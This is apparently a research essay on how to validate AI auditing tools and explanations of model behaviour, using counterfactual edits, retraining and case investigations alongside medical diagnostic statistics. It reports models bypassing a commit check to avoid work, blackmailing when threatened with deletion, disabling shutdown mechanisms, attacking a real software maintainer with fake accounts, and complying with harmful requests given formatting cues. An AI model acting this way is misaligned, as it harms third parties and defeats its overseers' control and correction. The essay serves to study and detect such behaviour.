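| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | 13 | False |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% | 7 | False |

The agent took the result for "upper" and "lower" as evidence that the names caused the error, since those words also suggest limits. It rejected the explanation that the model was avoiding criticism to be helpful, because the error persisted when the agent asked for bugs. But asking for bugs reduced the error more than renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower" did, so another investigator could reasonably conclude from the same numbers that the wording of the request matters too.

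Because of ambiguities like this, Karvonen and colleagues score predictions against the measured outcomes and not the written explanations. The labels use their thresholds of 50 and 15 points. Each investigation contributes up to two true claims and two false ones, each about a single edit. A true claim means only that one edit changes one behavior on one prompt, which is much narrower than an explanation but far easier to check.

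### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen's team used these claims to test three tools that had helped auditors with planted causes: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times.

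The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a random true claim than to a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool.

The result held when the researchers changed the number of tool calls or the amount of text each call returned. It also held for a second model, Qwen3-8B, including when that model reasoned in writing before it answered. GPT-5.5 predicted no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

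The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus recognized 63% of true claims, down from 73%, but rejected 81% of false ones, up from 74%. In medical terms, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Opus had become more reluctant to predict a change, without becoming better at telling true claims from false ones. If only 10% of the claims had been true, the same changes would have raised accuracy from 74% to 79%, and the tool would have seemed useful judging by accuracy alone.

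In one case, the autoencoder misled the predictor. A model with access to data from Twitch, a video streaming site, looked up the channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of another function, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the autoencoder, it had leaned toward the right answer.

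Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with planted causes to the location of the useful information. Narrow training leaves traces in a model's activations that often have nothing to do with the current prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behavior in CHIVE is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor already has. The missing information is whether that part of the prompt produced the behavior, and the tools rarely revealed this. An LLM judge found an explicit causal statement in the autoencoder's descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed.

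But the tasks also differ. Auditors of planted models usually have to come up with the hidden behavior or cause, while CHIVE's predictor only judges a candidate that someone else proposed. A tool might help with the first task and not the second. Karvonen's team tested this possibility on four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente's team had explained with natural language autoencoders, such as answering English prompts in Russian. Two older Claude models received only a description of each behavior. For every behavior, they named the published cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool may therefore not have been necessary for thinking of these causes, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

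### How reliable the labels are

The measured outcomes are themselves a reference standard that can err. One source of error is chance, since 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how often a behavior occurs. If the rate is p₁ before the edit and p₂ after it, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/30 + p₂(1 − p₂)/30]

The standard error is largest, at 12.9 percentage points, when both rates are 50%. The 95% margin of error is then about 25 points either way, so an edit that does nothing could easily appear to change the behavior by 15 or 20 points. For the renamed parameters, where the rates are far from 50%, the standard error is 7 points, and chance can't plausibly account for an 83-point change.

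The gap between the two thresholds keeps most chance errors out of the labels. Suppose an edit's real effect is to lower a behavior's rate by 25 points, from 62.5% to 37.5%. If researchers labeled an edit true whenever the measured change was at least 30 points, they would wrongly label about 40% of such edits true. With CHIVE's thresholds, about 3% would be labeled true, and about three quarters would get no label. An edit with a real effect of 15 points or less has less than a 0.5% chance of being labeled true, and one with a real effect of 50 points has about a 0.1% chance of being labeled false.

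These figures depend on the baseline being a fair sample, but CHIVE compares every edit in an investigation with the same 30 original answers. It also selects behaviors partly because they were common in those answers. If a behavior appeared unusually often in them by luck, even an edit that does nothing will seem to reduce it. Collecting a fresh baseline after screening would remove this bias.

The language model that recognizes the behavior can also make mistakes. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, every measured difference will be a fifth smaller than the real one, which is why the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A real change of 60 points would then appear as 48, and CHIVE would give the edit no label. A more serious error could occur if an edit changed the style of the answers and made the behavior harder to recognize, because the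 edit would then seem to remove a behavior that was still there.

### The cost of leaving out the middle

Medical researchers warn against dropping intermediate cases because those are often the ones a test gets wrong. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of dropping them when evaluating COVID-19 antibody tests. Their reference was a laboratory measurement of how well a person's blood blocks the virus, with values of 20 or more counting as positive. They first scored the tests on 856 people from a population study, then again without the 241 whose values lay between 1 and 100, a range they had chosen beforehand. They ran the second analysis only once.

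Every test scored higher when the intermediate cases were excluded. The sensitivity of the weakest of the four main tests rose from 85.3% to about 95%, while that of the best rose only from 97.2% to about 99%, which closed most of the gap between them. Another test reached 100% and moved into first place. The new scores resembled those the manufacturers had published from studies of clear-cut cases.

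A stricter reference can have a similar effect, particularly if it detects the same cases as the test. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2025) points out that such a reference can raise a test's estimated sensitivity even though the test performs no better in patients.

CHIVE's thresholds probably make its predictors look more accurate than they would be on all edits. In the randomNum case, two of the nine edits fell between the thresholds, and their interpretation was the most open to dispute. The comparison between tools could also change, because CHIVE leaves out moderate causes, and a tool that helped only with those would show no benefit.

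Auditors have ways around this that doctors lack. They can run the same prompt as often as they like. With 300 answers before and after the edit instead of 30, the largest standard error falls from 12.9 points to 4.1, which would settle many of the cases that are intermediate only by chance. Edits with moderate real effects would still be intermediate, but researchers could have the predictor estimate the size of the change and compare that estimate with the measured change. Every edit would then count in the evaluation, and researchers wouldn't have to classify a 35-point effect as "cause" or "not a cause".

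### What the filters remove

Karvonen's team also used three filters based on LLM judges to remove claims they considered unsuitable. The first keeps only causes that the judge considers concrete. The second keeps only claims that an agent reproduces when it repeats the experiment from a short description of the edit. The third removes edits that changed several things at once.

For Gemma, the first filter and a step that balanced true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,637. The reproduction check then removed about one in eight, leaving 1,433, and a final step reduced these to 1,294. Chance should rarely reverse such clear results, so most of the failures in the reproduction check probably came from behaviors that depend on the exact wording of the edit.

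In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a behavior of this kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 often rejects correct sums. When they asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", it answered no in all 20 attempts, but when they asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?", it never did. They tried dozens of rewordings and could easily measure the effect of each, but found no clear pattern in which ones trigger the error. CHIVE's first filter would probably remove such a case, although auditors might well want to know about it.

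Filtering could also have favored the predictor that had no tools. If a judge finds a cause concrete, a reader may be able to spot it in the conversation, which would leave little for a tool to add. Karvonen and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation on all 4,433 Gemma claims, and the tools still gave no gain. Scores were a few points lower overall, but the removed claims were still predictable. On the Qwen3-8B claims with the vaguest causes, Opus scored 0.822 from the conversation alone, and a copy of Qwen trained on the outcomes of other CHIVE experiments scored 0.848.

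Even the unfiltered set leaves out intermediate effects, behaviors that occur in fewer than 30% of answers, and investigations that the final judge rated poorly. It may also represent stronger models less well. After the first filter and the balancing step, 46% of the claims about Qwen3-8B remained, compared with 33% of those about a Qwen model with about 50 times as many parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that more capable models show fewer behaviors with a concrete cause. If this trend continues, CHIVE will cover a shrinking share of what the most advanced models do.

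### Removing the training data and training again

Editing a prompt can't show why a model learned to respond to a phrase. To test an explanation of that kind, researchers have to change the training data and train the model again. Outsiders can do this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute has released the whole training process.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, describes a behavior that emerged in OLMo 2 7B during ordinary preference training, in which a model learns to favor the accepted answer to a prompt over a rejected one. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words". Adding a formatting instruction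 to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the activations for the harmful answers with those for the earlier refusals. They then looked for training examples in which the accepted and rejected answers differed in the same way. In the highest-ranked examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. They changed the data in three ways, retrained the model each time, and measured harmful compliance on 120 requests from real conversations:

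| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked examples, about 8% of the data | 63% |
| Keep those examples but swap the accepted and rejected answers | 78% |
| Remove every example with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

The first result is good evidence that the flagged examples contributed to the behavior, but it does not show that they are the whole cause, since more than a third of the harmful compliance remained. The three percentages also cannot be shares of responsibility, because they add up to 225%. When causes overlap or work together, each can appear responsible for most of the effect, as with randomNum, where renaming either parameter alone removed most of the error.

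Swapping the answers gives weaker evidence about the original cause than removing the examples does, because it removes 30,000 examples of complying and also adds 30,000 examples of refusing. The added examples could reduce harmful compliance even if the removed ones had not caused it, just as aspirin lowers a fever that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

The third result shows that a change can work without identifying a unique cause. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data, and Xiao and Aranguri used four methods to rank them by how much they contributed to the behavior. Each method picked a different top four. Removing all of a model's examples also removes many harmless ones, so the 84% reduction doesn't show which examples mattered.

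Murray's team found stronger evidence in Tülu 3, another open model from Ai2, by varying the amount of suspect data. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 answered that he hadn't. Its training data contained about 250 examples that correctly rejected false claims of the same form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The fewer of these examples the researchers included, the less often the retrained models rejected true claims. Adding examples that accepted true claims also reduced these errors. But the 250 examples were not the only influence, because removing the larger dataset they came from made the model less likely to contradict users in general.

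The same team traced a simpler behavior almost completely to the training data. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appeared in more than 100,000 training examples. Models trained on data without the phrase never produced it.

Many behaviors can't be removed by filtering the training data. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), trained a simplified version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven of its behaviors, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behavior, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For every behavior except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on coding problems still produced most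 of the behaviors. They suspect that the model acquired the behaviors at an earlier stage and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out.

The same methods had worked on a planted cause. In a test where half of 12,000 training examples contained risky financial advice, an LLM judge identified 97% of these, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehavior. As with CHIVE, methods that worked on planted causes didn't work on most natural ones. The exception was refusal, which is close to the behavior that Xiao and Aranguri reduced.

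Results also vary between retraining runs, and one filter in Rosser and Lee's experiments seemed to work mainly because its retraining run had produced an unusually poor assistant.

### Judging a cause by its consequences

Nobody can directly determine what caused a model's behavior, so CHIVE and the retraining experiments change a suspected cause and check whether the behavior changes. If the parameter names caused the error, renaming them should reduce it, and if certain examples taught the model to comply, a model retrained without them should comply less. Researchers can then score an auditing method on whether it predicts such results.

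Doctors do something similar when they use a patient's response to treatment as a diagnostic test. A patient with a persistent cough may have tuberculosis or another bacterial infection. If laboratory tests find no tuberculosis, the doctor may prescribe an antibiotic that has little effect on tuberculosis. Improvement suggests another infection, and no improvement makes tuberculosis more likely. Divala, Fielding and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Utility of broad-spectrum antibiotics for diagnosing pulmonary tuberculosis in adults* that doctors prescribe at least 26.5 million courses of antibiotics a year for this purpose, although the evidence for the method is unclear.

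The response can mislead in both directions, for several reasons listed in an earlier protocol, *Sensitivity and specificity of using trial-of-antibiotics versus sputum mycobacteriology for diagnosis* (Divala, Fielding and colleagues, 2018). A patient with tuberculosis may also have another infection that the antibiotic cures, or may feel better because of a placebo effect. A patient without tuberculosis may fail to improve because the bacteria resist the drug. Model auditors face versions of the first and last problems, because an edit can remove one of several causes, or fail because another cause can sustain the behavior by itself.

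Auditors have better controls than doctors. A doctor can't find out how the same patient would have done without the antibiotic, but CHIVE runs the same model on the original prompt and the edited one.

Doctors can also wait to see what happens. Surgery can show whether a lump in a child's thyroid is cancer, but many children with a reassuring needle biopsy never have surgery. The review protocol *Diagnostic accuracy of fine needle aspiration biopsy for detection of malignancy* uses clinical follow-up as a substitute reference for these patients. Follow-up can miss cancers, because some patients never return and a slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms for years. Similarly, an auditor who waits to see whether a behavior returns after a repair may miss it if it is rare.

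Consequences are harder to use as a reference when the explanation is a paragraph of text instead of a prediction about one edit. Karvonen's team gave models' written explanations of their own behavior to other models and tested whether those readers predicted the effects of edits more accurately. Explanations from models trained for this task helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. An explanation's score therefore depended on which model read it.

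### Motives and other causes without a clean edit

Claims about what a model believed or intended are often hard to test with a clean edit. In a blog post about CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's own reports, the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This claim is reassuring mainly because it implies that the model would not have bypassed the check if it had seen this as illegitimate. To test that, researchers would have to change only the model's view of the check. Forbidding the bypass in the prompt would also change the model's instructions, so the model might bypass the check less often simply because it was following orders.

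Samuel Marks, who supervised the research, discusses a harder case in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026), a forum version of the work. A model might refrain from causing serious harm because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers could try to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but it is very hard to build a convincing test that gives a model the chance to kill someone. Marks considers CHIVE a fair test that lowered his confidence in the tools. He also thinks the tools are most likely to be useful where experiments on prompts are difficult or impossible, and CHIVE excludes such cases by design.

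This limits how useful a good score on CHIVE would be. Anyone who can run the edited prompt can measure its effect directly and doesn't need a tool to predict it. The tool would be valuable where nobody can run the edit, but the evaluator would then have to assume that it works as well as it did on the cases that could be checked. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a close substitute for those harder cases, since there is little reason to trust a tool with hidden causes if it can't identify simple, checkable ones. But the tools may also do better on the harder cases than on CHIVE, because most of the behaviors in CHIVE are fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly in its activations.

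## Case investigations, and the bias from checking only some cases

When a model does something alarming, such as deleting code that monitors it, its developer needs to know why before choosing a remedy. A filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that was trying to escape monitoring may look for a way around the filter. Researchers call the investigation of such an incident *model forensics*. It takes far more work per case than CHIVE's automated prompt edits, but it can address motives, which CHIVE mostly leaves out.

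*Model Incrimination* presents six tasks in which models behave in worrying ways, and a protocol for finding out why. The investigators first read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to collect possible explanations. This reasoning may not accurately describe what caused the behavior, so they then change the task and check whether the behavior changes as each explanation predicts. They want to distinguish a mistake, in which the model didn't realize it was doing harm, from misalignment, in which it knew the user would object and went ahead anyway.

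### A model that avoids work

In one case, the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to add an automatic type check, which looks for a common kind of programming error, to a software library and then commit one small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi went against its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be, so the researchers suspected laziness.

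If Kimi was avoiding work, it should use the workaround less often when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly.

Kimi might instead have misunderstood the task and believed it should leave the errors alone. If so, it should sometimes have given the same advice about someone else in the same position, but it never did.

The researchers then examined whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide the shortcut, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected it to choose a narrow review more often after a shortcut than after an honest fix, but found no sign of this.

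They concluded that the laziness is real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also warned that the last result could be misleading, because Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or known that the shortcut was wrong but been unwilling to conceal it.

As in medicine, a negative result is more reassuring when the test is more sensitive. Suppose the investigators initially put the chance that Kimi knew at 20%. If the review test detects 90% of models that know and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a negative result lowers that chance to about 3%. If the test detects only half of the models that know, a negative result lowers it only to about 12%. Nobody knows this test's sensitivity, but researchers could estimate it by running the test on models they had trained to take shortcuts knowingly.

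### Alarming behavior with ordinary explanations

The forensics researchers also collected ten cases in which alarming behavior had a more benign explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86% of runs when people threatened to delete it. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

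In another case, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. The behavior disappeared when the instructions gave the shutdown priority. In a third case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one specified tool, and it broke this rule after the tool stopped working. It followed the rule once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed.

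Either a harmful or a harmless motive could explain each of the three actions. The experiments rule out some explanations but don't always leave only one. A clear instruction might also restrain a model with a worse motive than confusion, and 18% is still a high rate of blackmail. The ten cases also don't show how often alarming behavior is harmless, because the researchers chose them to illustrate that it can be.

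A model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of its motives. In an earlier investigation, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content lowered the rate to 35%, roughly three times the effect of any other single change. Yet ethics was not the reason Kimi gave most often.

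Other motives clearly contributed, because the rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several at once. The recipient also mattered, as Kimi disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email went to the company's board, 23% when it went to a regulator and 11% when it went to landlords. Researchers who used Kimi's own explanations as the reference would therefore have marked an auditing tool wrong for naming the strongest cause.

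### Developers' accounts as references

Developers have training records that outsiders can't see, so their explanations are an obvious reference standard for causes that lie in training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

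Withdrawing the update was in effect a counterfactual experiment, but it tested only the update as a whole. OpenAI called its view of the separate changes an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model retrained without the new reward. If an auditing tool identified the user ratings as the cause, its result would match OpenAI's explanation, but both could be wrong. Companies also have an interest in how such explanations sound. However, OpenAI admitted that some testers had felt something was slightly off before the release, which makes its account more credible.

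Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* includes a test called "goblin mode", which alludes to the habit that OpenAI had found in its own models. Goodfire deliberately put goblins into the training data, and the trained model then mentioned them in about half of its responses. Goodfire's method found the altered examples and removed the effect. This shows that the method can find a planted cause, but it does not test OpenAI's explanation of the habit in its own models.

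The method also linked groups of examples in an ordinary dataset to behaviors that nobody had planted. After training on that dataset, models invented web links and flattered users who sent them nonsense about physics. Goodfire's changes to the training only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery, so these cases are less conclusive than the goblin case.

No published study appears to have scored an auditing tool against a developer's explanation of a natural cause. Karvonen's test with four published causes came close, but it used no auditing tool.

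Developers could let outsiders test tools against private records without releasing the records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, did this for the rates at which OpenAI's models fail. They had five models answer about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, then compared the failure rates in 19 categories with OpenAI's estimates from private ChatGPT conversations. The rates from public data were off by a factor of 3.6 on average. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the others.

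A developer could seal a record of what it had established about the causes of a behavior, then grade outsiders' reports against it. Sealing it first would keep the tools' results from influencing the reference, but would not correct mistakes in the record.

### Two investigations of one attack

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise with internet access. AISI found that models had taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

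AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation in October. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) began with a fairly benign explanation. Mythos had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked because it believed they were part of the exercise.

To test this, the researchers took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person on the real internet. Mythos then continued from the edited summary, while another program simulated the results of its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

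After about four additions, Mythos said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run, so the attack in these replays did not depend on a lack of evidence that the maintainer was real. When the team added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

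The team also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the results as support for *motivated reasoning*, in which a model wrongly concludes that its way of completing the task is acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly.

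One weakness of the replays is that they were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often.

Mythos took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the transcript of the worst run in depth, then the other eight. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) summarizes the behavior as severe overreach and dishonesty. Both organizations thus treat the attack as a failure of alignment rather than an innocent misunderstanding.

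They agree less about the newer models, which attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a dispute over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may partly explain the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5.

The teams' agreement on the attack itself is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigations would be, because they studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked. But their interests differ. AISI ran the test with the internet switched on, and Anthropic trained the model, so Anthropic had a reason to prefer a benign explanation. AISI has also given the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organization, for another review.

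Neither account fully explains why Mythos reasoned as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may work less well during long, difficult tasks than when it answers direct questions. Testing this would require detailed information about the training.

The contrast between Mythos's answers and its actions also weakens one of the Kimi results. Kimi gave sensible advice about someone else's task, which suggested that it had not misunderstood its own. But a model can answer a question correctly and still reason badly while it works. Six of the seven models in AISI's replays often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

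### How selective checking distorts a score

AISI and Anthropic investigated this run because of what happened in it, and they would probably have put much less effort into an uneventful one. Doctors also choose which patients get the reference when it is expensive or invasive. If the index test's result affects that choice, and researchers count only the patients who got the reference, their estimate of the index test's accuracy has *verification bias*.

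Take again the auditor with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%, which flags 310 of 1,000 behavior-cause pairs. Suppose that investigations always find the truth, but the team can afford only some of them. It investigates 80% of the flagged pairs and 10% of the others:

| | All pairs | Investigated | Real causes found | Wrong candidates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags the pair | 310 | 248 | 192 | 56 |
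| Auditor does not flag it | 690 | 69 | 6 | 63 |

Using only the investigated pairs, the team would calculate a sensitivity of 192/198, or 97.0%, and a specificity of 63/119, or 52.9%. The sensitivity would be misleadingly high because the team rarely looked for causes the auditor had missed.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It assumes that the investigated pairs in each row are representative of that row and scales them up to the row's full size. Of the investigated flagged pairs, 77.4% are real causes, which implies 240 among all 310. Of the investigated unflagged pairs, 8.7% are real causes, which implies 60 among all 690. In symbols, with T for the auditor's verdict and D for the truth,

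Se = P(T+)·P(D+|T+) / [P(T+)·P(D+|T+) + P(T−)·P(D+|T−)]

Sp = P(T−)·P(D−|T−) / [P(T−)·P(D−|T−) + P(T+)·P(D−|T+)]

The sensitivity is then 240/300, or 80%, and the specificity 630/700, or 90%, which are the true values.

The share of the auditor's reports that are correct, 77.4%, needs no adjustment if the team randomly chose which flagged pairs to investigate. A team that can investigate only flagged pairs can still publish this figure, but it can't estimate sensitivity.

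### How many cases to investigate

The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the six real causes found among the 69 unflagged pairs, because each one counts as ten. If the team had found three, it would have estimated a sensitivity of 89%, and if it had found nine, 73%. Chance alone typically moves such a count by two or three. The specificity would stay between 89% and 91% in either case.

More investigations of unflagged pairs narrow the range. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for the sensitivity if the team still investigates 248 flagged pairs:

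| Unflagged pairs investigated | Real causes expected among them | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 6 | 65–90% |
| 200 | 17 | 71–87% |
| 540 | 47 | 75–85% |
| 690 (all) | 60 | 75–84% |

The team could also divide the same 317 investigations better, by checking 117 flagged and 200 unflagged pairs. The margin of error for sensitivity would fall from about 12 percentage points to 8, while the margin for specificity would rise only from 2.5 to about 3.

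Even with no selection in which pairs are checked, measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points takes roughly 60 real causes, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 250. If 30% of the pairs are real causes, finding 60 would take about 200 investigations. If only 5% are, 1,000 fully investigated pairs would contain 50 real causes and leave a margin of 11 points. Case studies cover far fewer cases. A tool that identified the right cause in all six of the *Model Incrimination* tasks could still have a true success rate of only 54%.

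### Incidents chosen for their drama

The correction assumes that the choice of cases depends only on information the researchers recorded and used in the calculation. In the example, that information is whether the auditor flagged the pair. So among the unflagged pairs, a real cause must be as likely to be investigated as a wrong candidate. Statisticians call this condition *missing at random*. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 48 methods that correct for verification bias, only some of which assume this condition.

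Investigators who choose the most dramatic incidents are likely to violate this assumption. Suppose they pick the 69 unflagged pairs with the most shocking behavior, and 14 of those candidates are real causes, perhaps because people had thought harder about what might cause such behavior. The correction would then estimate 140 missed causes instead of 60, and an auditor sensitivity of 63%. If shocking behavior instead has unusual causes that nobody thought to list, fewer of the candidates will be real, and the sensitivity estimate will be too high.

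If the researchers rate how dramatic every behavior is before choosing which to investigate, they can apply the correction separately to dramatic and ordinary cases. This works only if they investigate some ordinary cases too, and if the ratings capture everything that influenced the choice, which could include news coverage or a worried executive. Choosing at random within each group keeps such influences out of the selection. The researchers can still investigate the dramatic incidents as long as they weight them correctly.

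Without an assumption about how pairs were chosen for investigation, the auditor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 23% to 98%. It would be 23% if all 621 uninvestigated unflagged pairs were real causes and none of the 62 uninvestigated flagged pairs were, and 98% in the opposite case.

The unchecked remainder can be very large. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, about 2% of the total. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

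Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but the detection rate could still be as low as 40%, and earlier searches had already found these four. Reviewing a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would test the first stage directly. Even if a sample of 300,000 contained no incidents, the true rate could still be 1 in 100,000, or about 4,700 missed incidents. The real number is probably far smaller, since a break-in over the internet would usually leave a web or network address for the search to find.

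### References of different quality

Researchers often use the best available reference for some cases and an easier, weaker one for the rest, instead of leaving the rest unchecked. This is called *differential verification*. A hospital might operate on patients with a positive scan and monitor the others for a year. An audit team might retrain the model to test each cause that its tool reports, but have someone read a few transcripts to check the other candidates.

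Suppose the team investigates all 310 flagged pairs with a method that is always right, and gives all 690 unflagged pairs a quick check that confirms half of the real causes and 1% of the wrong candidates. The quick check will confirm about 36 pairs, although the auditor missed 60 real causes, so the team will calculate a sensitivity of 87% instead of the true 80%. If the quick check confirms 10% of the wrong candidates, it will confirm 93 pairs, and the calculated sensitivity will be 72%.

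If the team knows the quick check's error rates, it can apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to the unflagged pairs and recover the 60 missed causes. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues identified three more elaborate methods, which adjust for the weaker reference and the unequal checking together. One of them, by De Groot and colleagues, is a Bayesian latent class model. For any of these methods, the team has to record which reference each pair received. If it mixes retraining experiments with quick readings in a single published list of "confirmed causes", nobody else can make the correction.

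### Adding verified cases to a latent class model

Albert and Dodd showed in a 2008 follow-up paper that thoroughly investigating a small set of cases can also improve a latent class model. Researchers fit the model to all the cases, treating the true status as known where they have checked it and as unobserved elsewhere. Albert and Dodd considered both random checking and checking that depended on the tests' results, and applied the method to a study of digital X-rays for stomach cancer.

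The earlier example in which auditors A and B share errors shows how much a few verified cases can help. Both auditors report the same 210 of the 1,000 pairs, and 28 of those are wrong. A latent class model that assumes independent errors fits the counts perfectly, yet it gives each of the 210 a 99% chance of being a real cause. If investigators check 50 of these pairs at random, they will find about seven wrong candidates, while the model predicts fewer than one. That gap is enough to show that the errors are not independent, although 50 investigations are too few to measure either auditor's sensitivity precisely.

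The method treats the verified cases as certain, but an investigation of a natural cause can be wrong. If A, B and the investigators all accept the same plausible explanation from the AI model's own transcript, the investigators will confirm the seven wrong candidates, and the false statistical model will appear to have passed its test.
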